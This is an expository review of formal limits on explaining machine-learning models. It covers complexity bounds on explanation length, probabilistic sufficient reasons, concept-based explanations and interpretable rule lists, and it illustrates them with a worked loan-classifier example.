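Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, applies Kolmogorov complexity to explanations. He treats an explanation as a second function *g* that imitates the model *f*, and counts it as simple if *K*(*g*) is small. His central theorem is that if *K*(*g*) is smaller than *K*(*f*) by more than a constant, *f* and *g* must disagree on at least one input.

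The proof is that if *g* agreed with *f* on every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *K*(*f*) could not be larger than *K*(*g*).

This theorem adds little to the definition. *K*(*f*) is the length of the shortest program that matches *f* on every input, so any shorter program must be wrong on at least one. The theorem applies equally to the loan classifier and to the largest neural network, and it doesn't show whether *K*(*f*) is a hundred bits or a hundred billion. A shorter explanation could still be right on all but one of 2¹⁰⁰ inputs.

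No one can compute *K*(*f*) in general. The file that stores a model, together with the code that runs it, is a program for that model, so its length gives an upper bound. Lower bounds are much harder to prove. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that every consistent system of axioms has a limit *L*, such that no one can use those axioms to prove that a particular object's Kolmogorov complexity exceeds *L*. Counting shows that most large tables of labels exceed *L*, but the axioms can't be used to prove this for any particular table. It may therefore be true but impossible to prove that a large trained network has no short program. Lower bounds on rule lists don't have this problem, because the language is so restricted.

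Rao also makes the stronger claim that almost all random functions of *n* yes/no features have no short explanation, even an approximate one. According to his theorem, any explanation at least about *n* bits shorter than the full table of 2ⁿ labels gets at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. This is false as stated. An explanation could list three quarters of the labels and guess the more common of the remaining labels for every other input. It would be a quarter shorter than the table but wrong on at most an eighth of inputs. The proof adds up the chance that each short explanation succeeds, and for lengths near that of the full table there are too many explanations for the total to stay small. The argument does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, so a weaker version of the claim holds.

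He concludes that no regulation can both allow unrestricted AI capabilities and require explanations that people can understand and that have negligible error. To support this, he would need to show that capable models lack explanations that are both short and nearly right. But the central theorem rules out only short explanations that are perfectly right, and only for models whose *K*(*f*) is large.

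### Performance, length and the complexity of the task

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) takes a more informative approach by starting from the task instead of the model. If a task is complicated and a model does it well, the model must contain a lot of information about the task, and so must any complete explanation of the model.

Their theorem covers models that give probabilities. Let *Q*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives to output *y* for input *x*. They measure performance by −log₂ *Q*(*y* | *x*), which is 0 bits if the model is certain of the correct output and 3 bits if it gives that output a probability of 1/8. A complete explanation for *x* is a text from which a fixed program can compute all these probabilities as precisely as anyone likes. Let ℓ be its length in bits, and let *K*(*y* | *x*) be the length of the shortest program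 that produces *y* when given *x*. Then

−log₂ *Q*(*y* | *x*) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ *K*(*y* | *x*) + *c*,

where *c* is a constant, possibly negative, that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output. The proof turns the explanation into a program for producing *y*:

1. Use the explanation to compute the probability of every possible output.
2. Lay the outputs end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as wide as its probability.
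3. Identify *y* by a binary fraction that falls within its stretch. A narrower stretch takes more digits to pin down, and the number needed is about −log₂ *Q*(*y* | *x*) plus a few.
4. Combine the explanation and these digits with a fixed decoding program. The result is a program that produces *y* from *x*, so it can't be shorter than *K*(*y* | *x*).

The term 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends and the digits begin. Averaging over the inputs and outputs that will occur in a task gives the same inequality for the whole task.

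Suzuki and Wang call the result a "quadrilemma". A complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness in most applications, because people can't change the environment and won't accept poor performance or explanations they can't interpret.

For a classifier with two labels, though, the theorem places no limit on how briefly a lender can explain one refusal. A program can print "approve" or "refuse", so *K*(*y* | *x*) is about one bit plus some fixed overhead. The constant in the inequality absorbs this, so even an explanation of zero length satisfies it.

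Longer outputs give a stronger lower bound on explanation length, but the bound can never be much more than the length of the output, because a program can always print the output directly. For a chatbot's 300-word answer, the bound is at most roughly 300 words, which people can easily read. For a high-resolution image, it could be much higher.

We can get a larger bound for a classifier by taking many labels together. We treat 10,000 inputs as one long input and their correct labels as one long output. Suppose the shortest program that produces the labels from the inputs is 6,000 bits long. Suppose also that a classifier gives each label it chooses a probability of 0.99 and is right 99% of the time. Using its probabilities to encode the correct labels takes about 0.015 bits for each input it gets right and 6.6 bits for each it gets wrong, or around 810 bits in total. A complete explanation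 of the classifier then needs roughly 5,200 bits, minus a small correction and the unknown constant. That is about 740 characters of plain text, or one long paragraph.

The bound keeps growing only if the correct labels need longer and longer programs as more inputs are added. If the labels followed the loan classifier's score table, one short program would produce them for any number of applicants. Randomness in the outcomes wouldn't make the bound grow either. If repayment depended partly on luck, the outcomes would be harder to produce with a short program, but also harder to predict by the same amount, and the two effects would cancel out. Suzuki and Wang make the same point by showing that replacing Kolmogorov complexity with entropy, the usual measure of unpredictability, leaves no bound on the explanation.

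Showing that the environment's exact probabilities have a long description is also not enough to rule out a short explanation. Suzuki and Wang construct environments whose probabilities take an arbitrarily long program to state, but are so close to a simple distribution that a model with a short explanation performs almost perfectly. The complexity has to affect performance, as it may well do in recognizing thousands of kinds of object in photographs, since a classifier needs to store something about what each kind looks like. But this is a guess, and the theorem gives no way to check it.

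Suzuki and Wang see little hope of computing the complexity term in practice. For language, they hypothesize that no short program can generate text well, because nobody got good results from text-generating programs until very large models came along.

The weights and code of a published language model explain its behaviour completely. Stored at 8 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 56 billion bits. Suzuki and Wang estimate that someone reading at a normal speed, 24 hours a day, would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading this model would take about 14 years. A shorter complete explanation might exist, but nobody knows how much shorter it could be.

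The theorem also applies only to completely faithful explanations, so it doesn't constrain an explanation that has tiny errors in the probabilities or is wrong about one input in a million. The paper acknowledges these limits and leaves for later work the question of how an explanation's length trades off against the size of its errors.

Measuring explanations by program length also ignores running time. The shortest program for a set of labels might take longer than the age of the universe to run, in which case a usable explanation would have to be longer. A program can also be short and exact without helping a reader. For example, if a network learned a board game entirely by playing against itself, the rules of the game, the training code and the starting random numbers are enough to reproduce every weight, and together they may be thousands of times smaller than the network. Someone who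 read them would have a complete description of the network but still wouldn't know why it chose a particular move.

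## Shortening an explanation by weakening its guarantee

Blanc and colleagues' approximate reasons can be much shorter than exact ones because they allow some exceptions. They are δ-sufficient reasons, meaning sets of features that, when fixed, keep the label with probability at least δ while the other features vary at random. In symbols, *S* is a δ-sufficient reason for *f*(*v*) if

Pr( *f*(*x*) = *f*(*v*) | *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for all *i* in *S* ) ≥ δ,

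where *x* is a random input. If every combination of values has some chance of occurring, δ = 1 gives back the exact definition. The ε in Blanc and colleagues' theorem is 1 − δ.

For the refused loan applicant, suppose we fix the lack of a steady income and toss a coin for each of the other four features. The applicant can reach 5 points only with no past defaults (2 points), low debt (2 points) and at least one of the account and the home (1 point each). This happens in 3 of the 16 equally likely outcomes, so the refusal stands with probability 13/16, or about 81%. A loan officer can therefore give the lack of a steady income as a 0.8-sufficient reason for the refusal, even though it isn't a sufficient reason under the exact definition.

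| Features fixed | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| No steady income | 13/16 |
| No steady income, no long-held account | 7/8 |
| No steady income, no long-held account, no home | 1 |

### Why one feature can replace 251

When a classifier has only five features, its explanations can't be shortened much. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 yes/no features. A "yes" on the first is worth 1,000 points, a "yes" on each of the others is worth 1 point, and the label is positive at 1,250 points or more. For an input with a "yes" on every feature, any exact reason has to include the first feature, since the other 999 can't reach 1,250 points by themselves. It also has to include at least 250 of the others, because the features left out might all be "no", so the shortest exact reason has 251 features.

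If only the first feature is fixed and a coin toss decides each of the rest, the label stays positive when at least 250 of the 999 tosses come up "yes". On average about 500 do, and the total is rarely more than 50 away from that. Subercaseaux and colleagues put the probability of keeping the label above 0.999999, which greatly understates it, since the chance of getting fewer than 250 is below 1 in 10⁵⁰. The exact reason uses 250 features to rule out an outcome that would almost never happen if the coin tosses described the inputs accurately.

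Their algorithm finds short reasons like this for any linear model with yes/no features. It gives each feature a score, which is the size of its weight, counted as positive if the feature's value pushes towards the label and negative if it pushes away. For the refused applicant, the lack of income scores 3, the missing account and home score 1 each, and the clean record and low debt score −2 each. The algorithm then works as follows:

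1. Sort the features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Choose a number *k* and fix the top *k* features.
3. Draw many random values for the rest and count how often the label survives.
4. If it survives often enough, try a smaller *k*. Otherwise try a larger one. Halve the range each time until one *k* is left.

This works because, with fair coin tosses, no other set of *k* features keeps the label with a higher probability than the top *k*, so we only need to search over values of *k* rather than over all sets of features.

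Sampling can't reliably distinguish a probability just above δ from one just below it. The algorithm therefore first draws its actual target at random from between δ − ε and δ + ε, so the target is unlikely to fall very close to any of the few probabilities the algorithm has to check. With probability at least 1 − γ, it returns the smallest possible reason for that target. The running time grows roughly as *n*/(ε²γ²) for *n* features, and the researchers say that 500 features with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01 already takes a lot of computation.

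A small change in δ, the probability that an explanation guarantees, can make a large difference to the explanation's length. Suppose one feature is worth 5,000 points, 10,000 others are worth 1 point each, and approval takes 10,000 points. For an applicant with a "yes" on everything, fixing the big feature keeps the approval with probability just over 50%. Raising that to 60% takes about 25 more features. With a million small features and the points scaled up to match, it takes about 250 more. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that the ratio between the two explanation lengths can grow almost as fast as the square root of the number of features, for any δ and any increase in it. They also argue that a bank customer won't care whether an explanation holds for 95% of similar applicants or 94.9997%. If so, choosing δ = 0.95 because it is a familiar number may make the explanation much longer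 without helping the customer.

### The probability depends on who the other applicants are

The 13/16 for the refused applicant is based on the assumption that half of all applicants have defaulted on a loan and half have high debt. Suppose instead that 90% have no past defaults and 80% have low debt, independently, while the account and the home each still have a probability of 50%. Then 54% of applicants without a steady income get the loan, so the lack of income leads to a refusal with a probability of only 46%, although neither the classifier nor the applicant has changed. An exact reason guarantees the decision regardless of how common each feature is among applicants.

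The sorting method for linear models also relies on the coin tosses giving every feature the same probability. If 99% of applicants have a feature, fixing it achieves little, however many points it carries, because it will nearly always have the right value anyway. Subercaseaux and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method exists when features have different probabilities.

Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, measured how misleading a guarantee can be when it is estimated on unrealistic inputs. They examined Anchors, a 2018 method that looks for a set of features that nearly guarantees the label, and tests each candidate set on randomly altered copies of the input. They used a classifier that told handwritten 3s from 5s, and set Anchors to find explanations that would hold 95% of the time. They then fitted a statistical model to the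 images, used it to fill in the pixels outside each explanation realistically, and checked how often the classifier gave the same label. The average over 50 test images was 66%, compared with 50% for random guessing between the two labels.

Their own method reached 86% when it used the same number of pixels as Anchors for each image, and 99% with ten pixels. It had an advantage because it chose its pixels using the same statistical model that was later used to test them. The problem doesn't arise with all data. On census records with 11 features, Anchors' explanations held 98% of the time with about two features each. Exact explanations for the same records needed 4.3 features on average, and Wang and colleagues reached 95% with two.

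Their method maximizes the classifier's average output over the realistic inputs that share the fixed features, instead of the probability of keeping the label, which is too hard to compute. For some kinds of model, a program can calculate this average exactly. A high average guarantees a minimum probability of keeping the label. If *T* is the cutoff for a positive label, *U* is the highest possible output given the fixed features, and *E* is the average output, then the label stays positive with probability greater than (*E* − *T*)/(*U* − *T*). With a cutoff of 0.5, a maximum of 1 and an average of 0.9, that probability is greater than 80%, because the average would be lower than 0.9 if a fifth or more of the outputs were below the cutoff.

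Under a realistic distribution, a δ-sufficient reason can include a feature that the classifier never uses. Suppose the lender also records each applicant's district but gives no points for it. If hardly anyone in one district has a steady income or a long-held account, then applicants who live there are very likely to be refused, and the district alone could be a δ-sufficient reason. That would be true of the lender's applicants, but it could mislead someone into thinking that the model uses the district. With coin tosses, a feature that the classifier ignores can never raise the probability of refusal. The coin-toss distribution may therefore be better for understanding how the model works, and the realistic one for predicting its decisions.

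### More facts can make a reason weaker

An exact reason still guarantees the decision if we add a feature to it, but adding a feature to a probabilistic reason can make the decision less likely. If we fix only the applicant's lack of a steady income, the refusal holds with probability 13/16. If we also fix the clean repayment record, the probability falls to 5/8, and if we fix the low debt as well, it falls to 1/4. It falls because the clean record and the low debt, though as true of the applicant as the lack of income, count in the applicant's favour.

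Weakening the guarantee breaks the deletion algorithm, which assumes that a feature needed now will still be needed after others are removed. Suppose a classifier reads two digits and answers "no" only when exactly one of them is a 7. On the input 7, 7 it answers "yes". Fixing both digits guarantees that answer. Fixing only one keeps it with probability 1/10, because the other digit must also be a 7, while fixing neither keeps it with probability 82/100. With δ = 0.8, the deletion algorithm can't drop either digit first, so it keeps both, even though fixing neither would meet the threshold.

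Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, call such a set locally minimal because no single feature can be removed, although several together might be. They recommend using locally minimal sets, which can be found quickly for decision trees, and report that in their experiments these sets were usually minimal in the full sense too. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that the two kinds of set are always the same for linear models with independent features.

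For decision trees, finding a set that is certain to be minimal is much harder. Subercaseaux and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that no fast method exists for δ below 1 unless P = NP, although one does exist for exact reasons. The probability for any one set is easy to compute by adding up the tree's branches, but there are too many sets to try. They also cite a 2023 result by Alexander Kozachinskiy that, under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, every fast method will sometimes return a set almost *n* times larger than necessary, even if the method is allowed to miss δ by a small margin. The problem is harder still for neural networks, because finding a smallest set would remain hard even if a program could instantly count the exceptions to each candidate.

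A probabilistic reason may be far shorter than any exact one, but except for linear models, nobody knows a fast method that is guaranteed to find one close to the shortest.

### Averaging over the whole model

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, found that some of these difficulties disappear if the question is about the whole model. A set of features *S* is a global δ-sufficient reason if keeping an applicant's values for *S* and randomly redrawing the rest leaves the label unchanged with probability at least δ, averaged over all applicants. For the loan classifier with coin-toss features, this average is 0.695 when only income is fixed and 0.766 when income and past defaults are fixed.

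Fixing another feature can never lower this average. If a share *p* of the applicants with the same values for the features in *S* get the loan, two random members of that group have the same label with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is smallest when the group is evenly divided. Fixing one more feature splits the group into smaller ones. If some of these are more evenly divided than the original group, others must be more lopsided, and because the expression is a U-shaped curve, the increases in the average at least make up for the decreases. Fixing the repayment record as well as income raises the average for all applicants from 0.695 to 0.766, but it lowers the refused applicant's own probability from 13/16 to 5/8 because it puts that applicant in a more evenly divided group.

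With this property, called monotonicity, the deletion algorithm again finds a minimal set, because if removing any one feature takes the average below δ, removing several can't bring it back up. For decision trees with independent features, the whole problem then becomes tractable, but the version for a single decision does not. For neural networks and large collections of trees, it becomes tractable if the average runs over a fixed dataset rather than all possible inputs.

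When features are independent, the average is also supermodular, meaning that a feature adds at least as much when more of the others are already fixed. Knowing whether a loan applicant owns a home raises the average from 0.5 to 0.508 if nothing else is known, but from 0.9375 to 1 if the other four features are already known. A simple way to look for the smallest set is to repeatedly add the feature that raises the average most. Bassan and colleagues show that, because of supermodularity, this method's result on a fixed dataset is larger than the smallest possible set by at most a constant factor. For a single decision, they prove that no fast method can guarantee any such limit unless P = NP.

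The guarantee on size requires a fixed dataset with exactly independent features, which real records almost never have. The result on minimal sets doesn't need independence, but a minimal set computed from a dataset can be tiny and give no information about the model. If every applicant in the records has a slightly different income, then income alone meets the condition with δ = 1, because the only recorded applicant with that income is the one we started with. Rounding incomes into bands would help, though the explanation would then depend on the bands.

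A global reason also does not answer the refused applicant's question. With δ = 0.75, income and past defaults are a smallest global reason for the loan classifier. Fixing this applicant's values for those two features preserves the refusal with probability only 5/8, and one of them, the clean record, counted in the applicant's favour. An auditor could learn from a global reason which columns of the form largely determine the lender's decisions, but would still need the score table to learn how.

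### Shortening the vocabulary instead

Another way to shorten an explanation is to put more information in each item. Suppose the lender defines "few ties" as having neither a long-held account nor a home. The exact reason for the refusal then shrinks from three items to two: no steady income and few ties. No information is lost, because anyone can look up the definition and check the points, but the reader has to spend time learning the definition.

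Image classifiers have no such definitions. Canizales and colleagues, who state reasons in terms of concepts instead of pixels, get their definitions from CLIP, a separate model trained to match pictures with captions. For each concept, they feed CLIP dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a plate", and average the resulting lists of numbers to get a direction that represents the concept. A linear formula, fitted on training images, translates between CLIP's numbers and those inside the classifier. To erase a concept, they adjust the numbers for an image until nothing is left along that direction. A set of concepts counts as sufficient if the label stays the same when they erase every other concept in a vocabulary of 150 to 300.

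Most of the explanations they found had at most eight concepts, few enough for the readers in Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment. For most of the groups of images they studied, such as all the correctly labelled cars, ten or fewer explanations together covered every image. Many explanations were a single word. "Reptile" was sufficient for 94% of one set of frog pictures, and "taxi" for 86% of one set of cars. The number of short explanations is partly a result of the search method, because one of its three procedures never considered sets of more than two concepts.

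The guarantee is also weaker than full sufficiency. A full check would restore the erased concepts in every possible combination, which is far too many to try. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring a concept never changes the label, so that one check with everything else erased is enough. The same assumption failed for the loan applicant, where adding a true fact made the refusal less likely. Canizales and colleagues tested their assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts at a time, and the label stayed the same in 53% to 99% of the checks, depending on the network and the class. These explanations are in effect δ-sufficient reasons without a fixed value of δ.

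The words in an explanation may also not mean what they appear to mean. For satellite photographs of farmland, "plate" was a sufficient reason for 99% of the images that one network correctly labelled as annual crops. For another network, the leading reasons for the same label included "modest", "memorial" and "jacket". It seems more likely that the direction CLIP assigns to "plate" happens to lie close to whatever the network uses to recognize crops than that fields seen from above have something in common with plates. In that case, the explanation may accurately describe a direction in the network even though what it says about plates is false.

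The procedure does not guarantee that a concept matches its name. The researchers compared a few concepts, such as wings and horns, with detectors trained on labelled images, and the translation between models worked much less well for one of the three networks. They also had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judge which concepts were relevant to each class. This check can identify "plate" as odd, but it measures whether an explanation is plausible, and a sensible name can be attached to the wrong direction as easily as an odd one.

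Canizales and colleagues ran a more direct test by editing the photographs. They took concepts whose erasure inside the network changes the label, such as "sea" and "freight" for a ship, and used an image generator to remove those things from the pictures. The network still labeled 96% of the edited images correctly, and the removed concepts were still present inside it. They conclude that networks infer concepts from context, so that a ship suggests the sea even on a white background. But the experiment can't rule out that the direction named "sea" never stood for visible water and instead meant something like "ship". Either way, a reader who learned that the label depended on the sea would wrongly expect it to change when the sea was removed from the picture.

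## Training a model that has short explanations

The methods so far take the classifier as given and look for the best explanation of it. Someone who can still change the model can instead train one that has short explanations.

### Penalising size

The usual approach is to make size part of what training minimizes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, states the goal as finding the model *f*, from a family such as decision trees or rule lists, with the lowest value of

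(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × size(*f*).

The size of a tree can be its number of leaves, and the size of a rule list is its number of rules. A rule list gives each case the label of the first rule that fits it, or a default label if no rule fits. The penalty for each extra rule is λ, so with λ = 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it lowers the training error by at least one percentage point.

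Suppose the lender has records of 32 borrowers, one for each combination of the five features, and the borrowers who repaid are exactly those who score 5 or more. The table compares four rule lists that refuse everyone they don't explicitly approve.

| Who gets approved | Rules | Errors | Cost at λ = 0.1 | Cost at λ = 0.05 | Cost at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 1 | 6 | 0.288 | 0.238 | 0.198 |
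| Steady income, or no defaults and low debt | 2 | 4 | 0.325 | 0.225 | 0.145 |
| Any two of steady income, no defaults and low debt | 3 | 2 | 0.363 | 0.213 | 0.093 |
| The five exact combinations | 5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.050 |

Of these four, the one-rule list is best at λ = 0.1, the three-rule list at 0.05 and the exact list at 0.01.

Finding the best of all possible lists is much harder, because their number grows exponentially. Older methods such as CART, from 1984, add one condition at a time and take whichever helps most at that point, so nobody knows how far the result is from the best. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) introduced CORELS, a program that finds the best list. It builds lists rule by rule and calculates the lowest total penalty, for errors and rules, that any extension of an unfinished list could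 have. Later rules can't correct a case that an earlier rule has already got wrong, and every rule adds λ to the penalty, so the errors and rules so far set a minimum. If that minimum is higher than the penalty of the best complete list found so far, CORELS discards the unfinished list and all its extensions. In the lender's case with λ = 0.1, once the search has found the one-rule list, it can ignore every list of three or more rules, since their penalty is at least 0.3 even with no errors.

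When the search ends, CORELS has examined or ruled out every list that can be made from its candidate rules, which proves that none has a lower objective value than the list it returns. On data with thousands of cases and hundreds of candidate rules, it generally found the best list in seconds and finished the proof within about ten minutes. The proof covers only the training data, and the list can do worse on new cases.

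Similar methods can produce score tables like the lender's by restricting the points to small whole numbers and adding a penalty of λ for each feature that is given nonzero points.

A large model can also give short reasons. Rudin describes a lender that refuses anyone who meets any of several hundred combinations of conditions, such as a recent late payment and a high share of late payments overall. A refused applicant needs to see only the combination that applied. Approvals are harder to explain, because a sufficient reason for an approval has to rule out every combination.

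### The case for replacing black boxes

Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models like these instead of explaining complicated ones afterwards. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. It takes more than 130 factors into account, and its formula is secret. From data on people in Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced a list that predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who is

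- 18 to 20 years old and male,
- 21 to 23 years old with two or three prior offences, or
- any age with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward County data, this list and COMPAS have similar rates of both kinds of error.

This is good evidence that the extra factors in COMPAS didn't make it more accurate there. It is weaker evidence about machine learning in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Angelino and colleagues provide more relevant evidence, since their rule lists performed as well as random forests, which combine many decision trees, on the same data. They also warn that the lists make predictions but don't identify causes. Training a list gives a wrongly predicted arrest no more weight than a missed one.

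Rudin claims more broadly that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on carefully prepared tables of meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Seeing what a model was doing let the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them helped more than changing the algorithm. She also cites a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked for black boxes with explanations. Interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on the competition's data.

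Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain typing mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

She considers several objections. Interpretable models take more computing time and expertise to build, but she thinks this extra effort is small compared with the harm from a flawed model in a court or hospital. Publishing a model may let people game it, but she argues that a system open to gaming was probably measuring the wrong things. Companies also have little reason to develop a three-rule list that anyone can copy. She thinks only policy can solve this, and suggests banning black boxes for some high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would require sellers to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

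Another objection is that complex models find patterns that people miss. Rudin answers that an interpretable model might find the same pattern. This is her least convincing reply, because it assumes that the pattern can be stated briefly in the terms that model uses. A majority vote, for example, is a simple pattern, but an ordinary set of rules for it can be far too long to read. She accepts that deep networks have a large advantage on images, and that limiting a model to a few pixels would not help a reader understand it. For images, she favours networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. She also says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but that is only her own experience.

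### Replacing a model and imitating it

A surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate a complicated one. Rudin objects that a surrogate must be wrong on some inputs, since nobody would need the original if the surrogate always matched it.

The same algorithm can produce a replacement or a surrogate, depending on the labels it learns from. If it learns from outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid, the lender can use the resulting model as a replacement, and the model's rules are then the reasons for the lender's decisions. A model trained on the decisions of a black box that stays in use is a surrogate, and its rules are only a guess at the reasons for those decisions.

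The three-rule list in the table agrees with the lender's score table on 30 of the 32 possible applicants, or 94%. It approves anyone with no past defaults and low debt, which includes the applicant the lender refused. If the lender adopted the list as its model, this applicant would get the loan. If it kept the score table and handed out the list as an explanation, the applicant would be refused and then read that people like them are approved, a contradiction that can't be seen from the 94% figure alone.

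A surrogate can also match a model's decisions while relying on different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it even after accounting for age and criminal history, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems not to be linear and may not use race at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a linear model could give weight to race to compensate for a nonlinear relationship it can't fit. Outsiders can't determine whether COMPAS uses race because its formula is secret.

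Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies to surrogates but not to every explanation of a black box. A sufficient reason that a solver has checked is true of the original model, though it may be too long to be useful.

### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin's optimism rests partly on an argument that Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, work out in detail. It concerns the Rashomon set, named after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. This is the set of all models in some family that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

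error(*f*) ≤ error(best model) + θ,

where θ is a small allowance, such as one percentage point. If a large share of the family is in this set, the argument goes, at least one of its members is probably simple.

Semenova and colleagues first suppose that the simple models are a random sample of the whole family. If 1% of 100,000 models are nearly as accurate as the best, a random sample of 526 will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. They acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample, and this can change the result. Among all possible functions of the lender's five features, exactly 529 make at most two errors on the 32 cases, whatever the correct labels are. If the labels follow the score table, those 529 include the three-rule list, but if the labels follow parity, no tree that checks at most four features per applicant gets more than half of the cases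 right. The Rashomon set contains 529 functions in both cases, so its size alone can't show that a simple model exists.

A more realistic version of the theorem adds two conditions. The measure of error must change only gradually as the model changes, and every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model close to it. A larger set then contains more simple models. But the second condition is the main reason an accurate simple model exists. If even one accurate model has a simple model close to it, the two have similar errors, so the simple one is nearly as accurate. The researchers say that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice, so they suggest an indirect sign. If many different algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to be worth the effort.

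Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, suggest why this happens so often with records about people. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on luck, so similar applicants have different outcomes. With labels this noisy, a complex model fits accidents in the training data and does worse on new cases. An analyst who tests models on new cases will notice and switch to a simpler family, such as shallower trees. A larger share of the models in that family are nearly as good as its best one, which improves the chances of finding an even simpler model.

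They tested parts of this account. On 14 datasets, the share of trees that were nearly best fell as the allowed depth rose from one to seven. On 12 datasets, randomly flipping up to a quarter of the labels tended to increase the number of nearly-best trees. They also prove that this share is larger for shallower trees, assuming that every leaf of every nearly-best tree is right clearly more often than wrong and that some features are too weak to give a nearly-best tree by themselves. They say that the evidence linking noise to the number of good models is mostly experimental. The account gives less reason to expect simple models for tasks such as reading clear handwriting, where the correct labels are rarely in doubt.

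### How accurate short formulas are

Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy is lost by using very short models in *Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice*. They turned three public datasets into yes/no features, splitting each numerical feature at its median. They defined a formula's length as the number of features, "and"s, "or"s and "not"s in it. For each length, a solver found the formula with the fewest errors on half of the data. They then tested that formula on the other half and stopped at the length where adding symbols no longer improved accuracy on that half.

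For German credit records, the result was a formula of length 6. It rejects only applicants who have an overdrawn account, a longer-than-average loan and no managerial job.

| Data | Formula length | Error | Errors of older methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 6 | 0.27 | 0.25 (naive Bayes), 0.24 (neural network) |
| Breast cancer | 8 | 0.047 | 0.026 (naive Bayes), 0.032 (best of several) |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 7 | 0.14 | 0.10 (naive Bayes), 0.04 (neural network) |

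The credit formula is competitive with the other methods, but none of them learned much from these data. Approving everyone gives an error of 0.30, because 700 of the 1,000 applicants have the positive label. The other two formulas do far better than always guessing the more common label, which would be wrong in more than a third of cases. But the cancer formula makes nearly twice as many mistakes as naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, and the radar formula makes more than three times as many as a neural network from 1989. Jaakkola and colleagues attribute the radar result to the rough yes/no conversion.

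These figures come from a single random split of each dataset. The researchers also used the test half to choose the length, which makes the errors look slightly lower than they would be on new data. The methods in the last column date from 1989 to 2003, so the comparison doesn't show how short formulas would do against current methods.

Short formulas also have a statistical advantage. With *k* yes/no features and *n* training cases, the lowest error that any formula can reach on the training data is on average at most ½√(2ᵏ/*n*) below the lowest error possible on new data. This bound is about 0.045 for three features and 1,000 cases. For ten features and the same number of cases it is about 0.5, which guarantees nothing. The search is large even for short formulas. Kuusisto and Janhunen (2023) count about 17 billion candidates of length 9 for the credit data in their talk on the same work,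 *Explaining with Short Boolean Formulas in Practice*.

### When a small tree can come close

Experiments like these can't show which classifiers have small approximations in general. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study this for decision trees whose questions all come from a fixed set *H* of simple yes/no tests. They ask how deep a tree has to be to imitate a classifier *c*, and use these definitions:

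- *c* is approximable by *H* if, for every distribution of inputs and every ε > 0, some finite tree disagrees with *c* with probability at most ε.
- *c* is interpretable by *H* if a single function of ε limits the depth needed for every distribution, at least once ε is small enough for that distribution.
- *c* is uniformly interpretable by *H* if such a limit holds for every distribution and every ε.

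Their theorem assumes that *H* has finite VC dimension, which means there is a largest number of points that its tests can label in every possible way. Exactly one of three cases then holds:

1. *c* is not approximable by *H*.
2. *c* is approximable but not interpretable by *H*.
3. *c* is uniformly interpretable by *H* at constant depth. The limit depends only on *c* and *H*, and not on the distribution or on ε.

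There are no intermediate cases, such as a classifier whose trees must get slowly deeper as ε shrinks. If *H* has infinite VC dimension, the limit in the third case may grow, but no faster than the logarithm of 1/ε. Whether it ever has to grow is an open question.

A disc drawn on a plane illustrates all three cases. In the first, the tests can only check which side of a vertical line a point is on. No tree can then separate a point inside the disc from a point outside it on the same vertical line, so the disc is not approximable. In the second, the lines can have any angle, and a tree can get as close to the disc as anyone likes, but it needs more and more lines when the points crowd around the edge. In the third, no points ever fall in a narrow ring just outside the disc, so a polygon with a fixed number of sides fits inside the ring and separates the points correctly.

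The proof depends on whether trees of some fixed depth *d* can beat random guessing by a fixed margin on every distribution. If they can, a majority vote among a fixed number of these trees is right on every point of a suitably chosen sample, and accurate on the whole distribution. A single tree can compute the vote by applying all their tests in sequence, so its depth is also fixed. If they can't, then for every depth there is a distribution on which trees of that depth don't beat random guessing by the margin. For any proposed limit on depth, mixing these distributions can produce one that requires a deeper tree.

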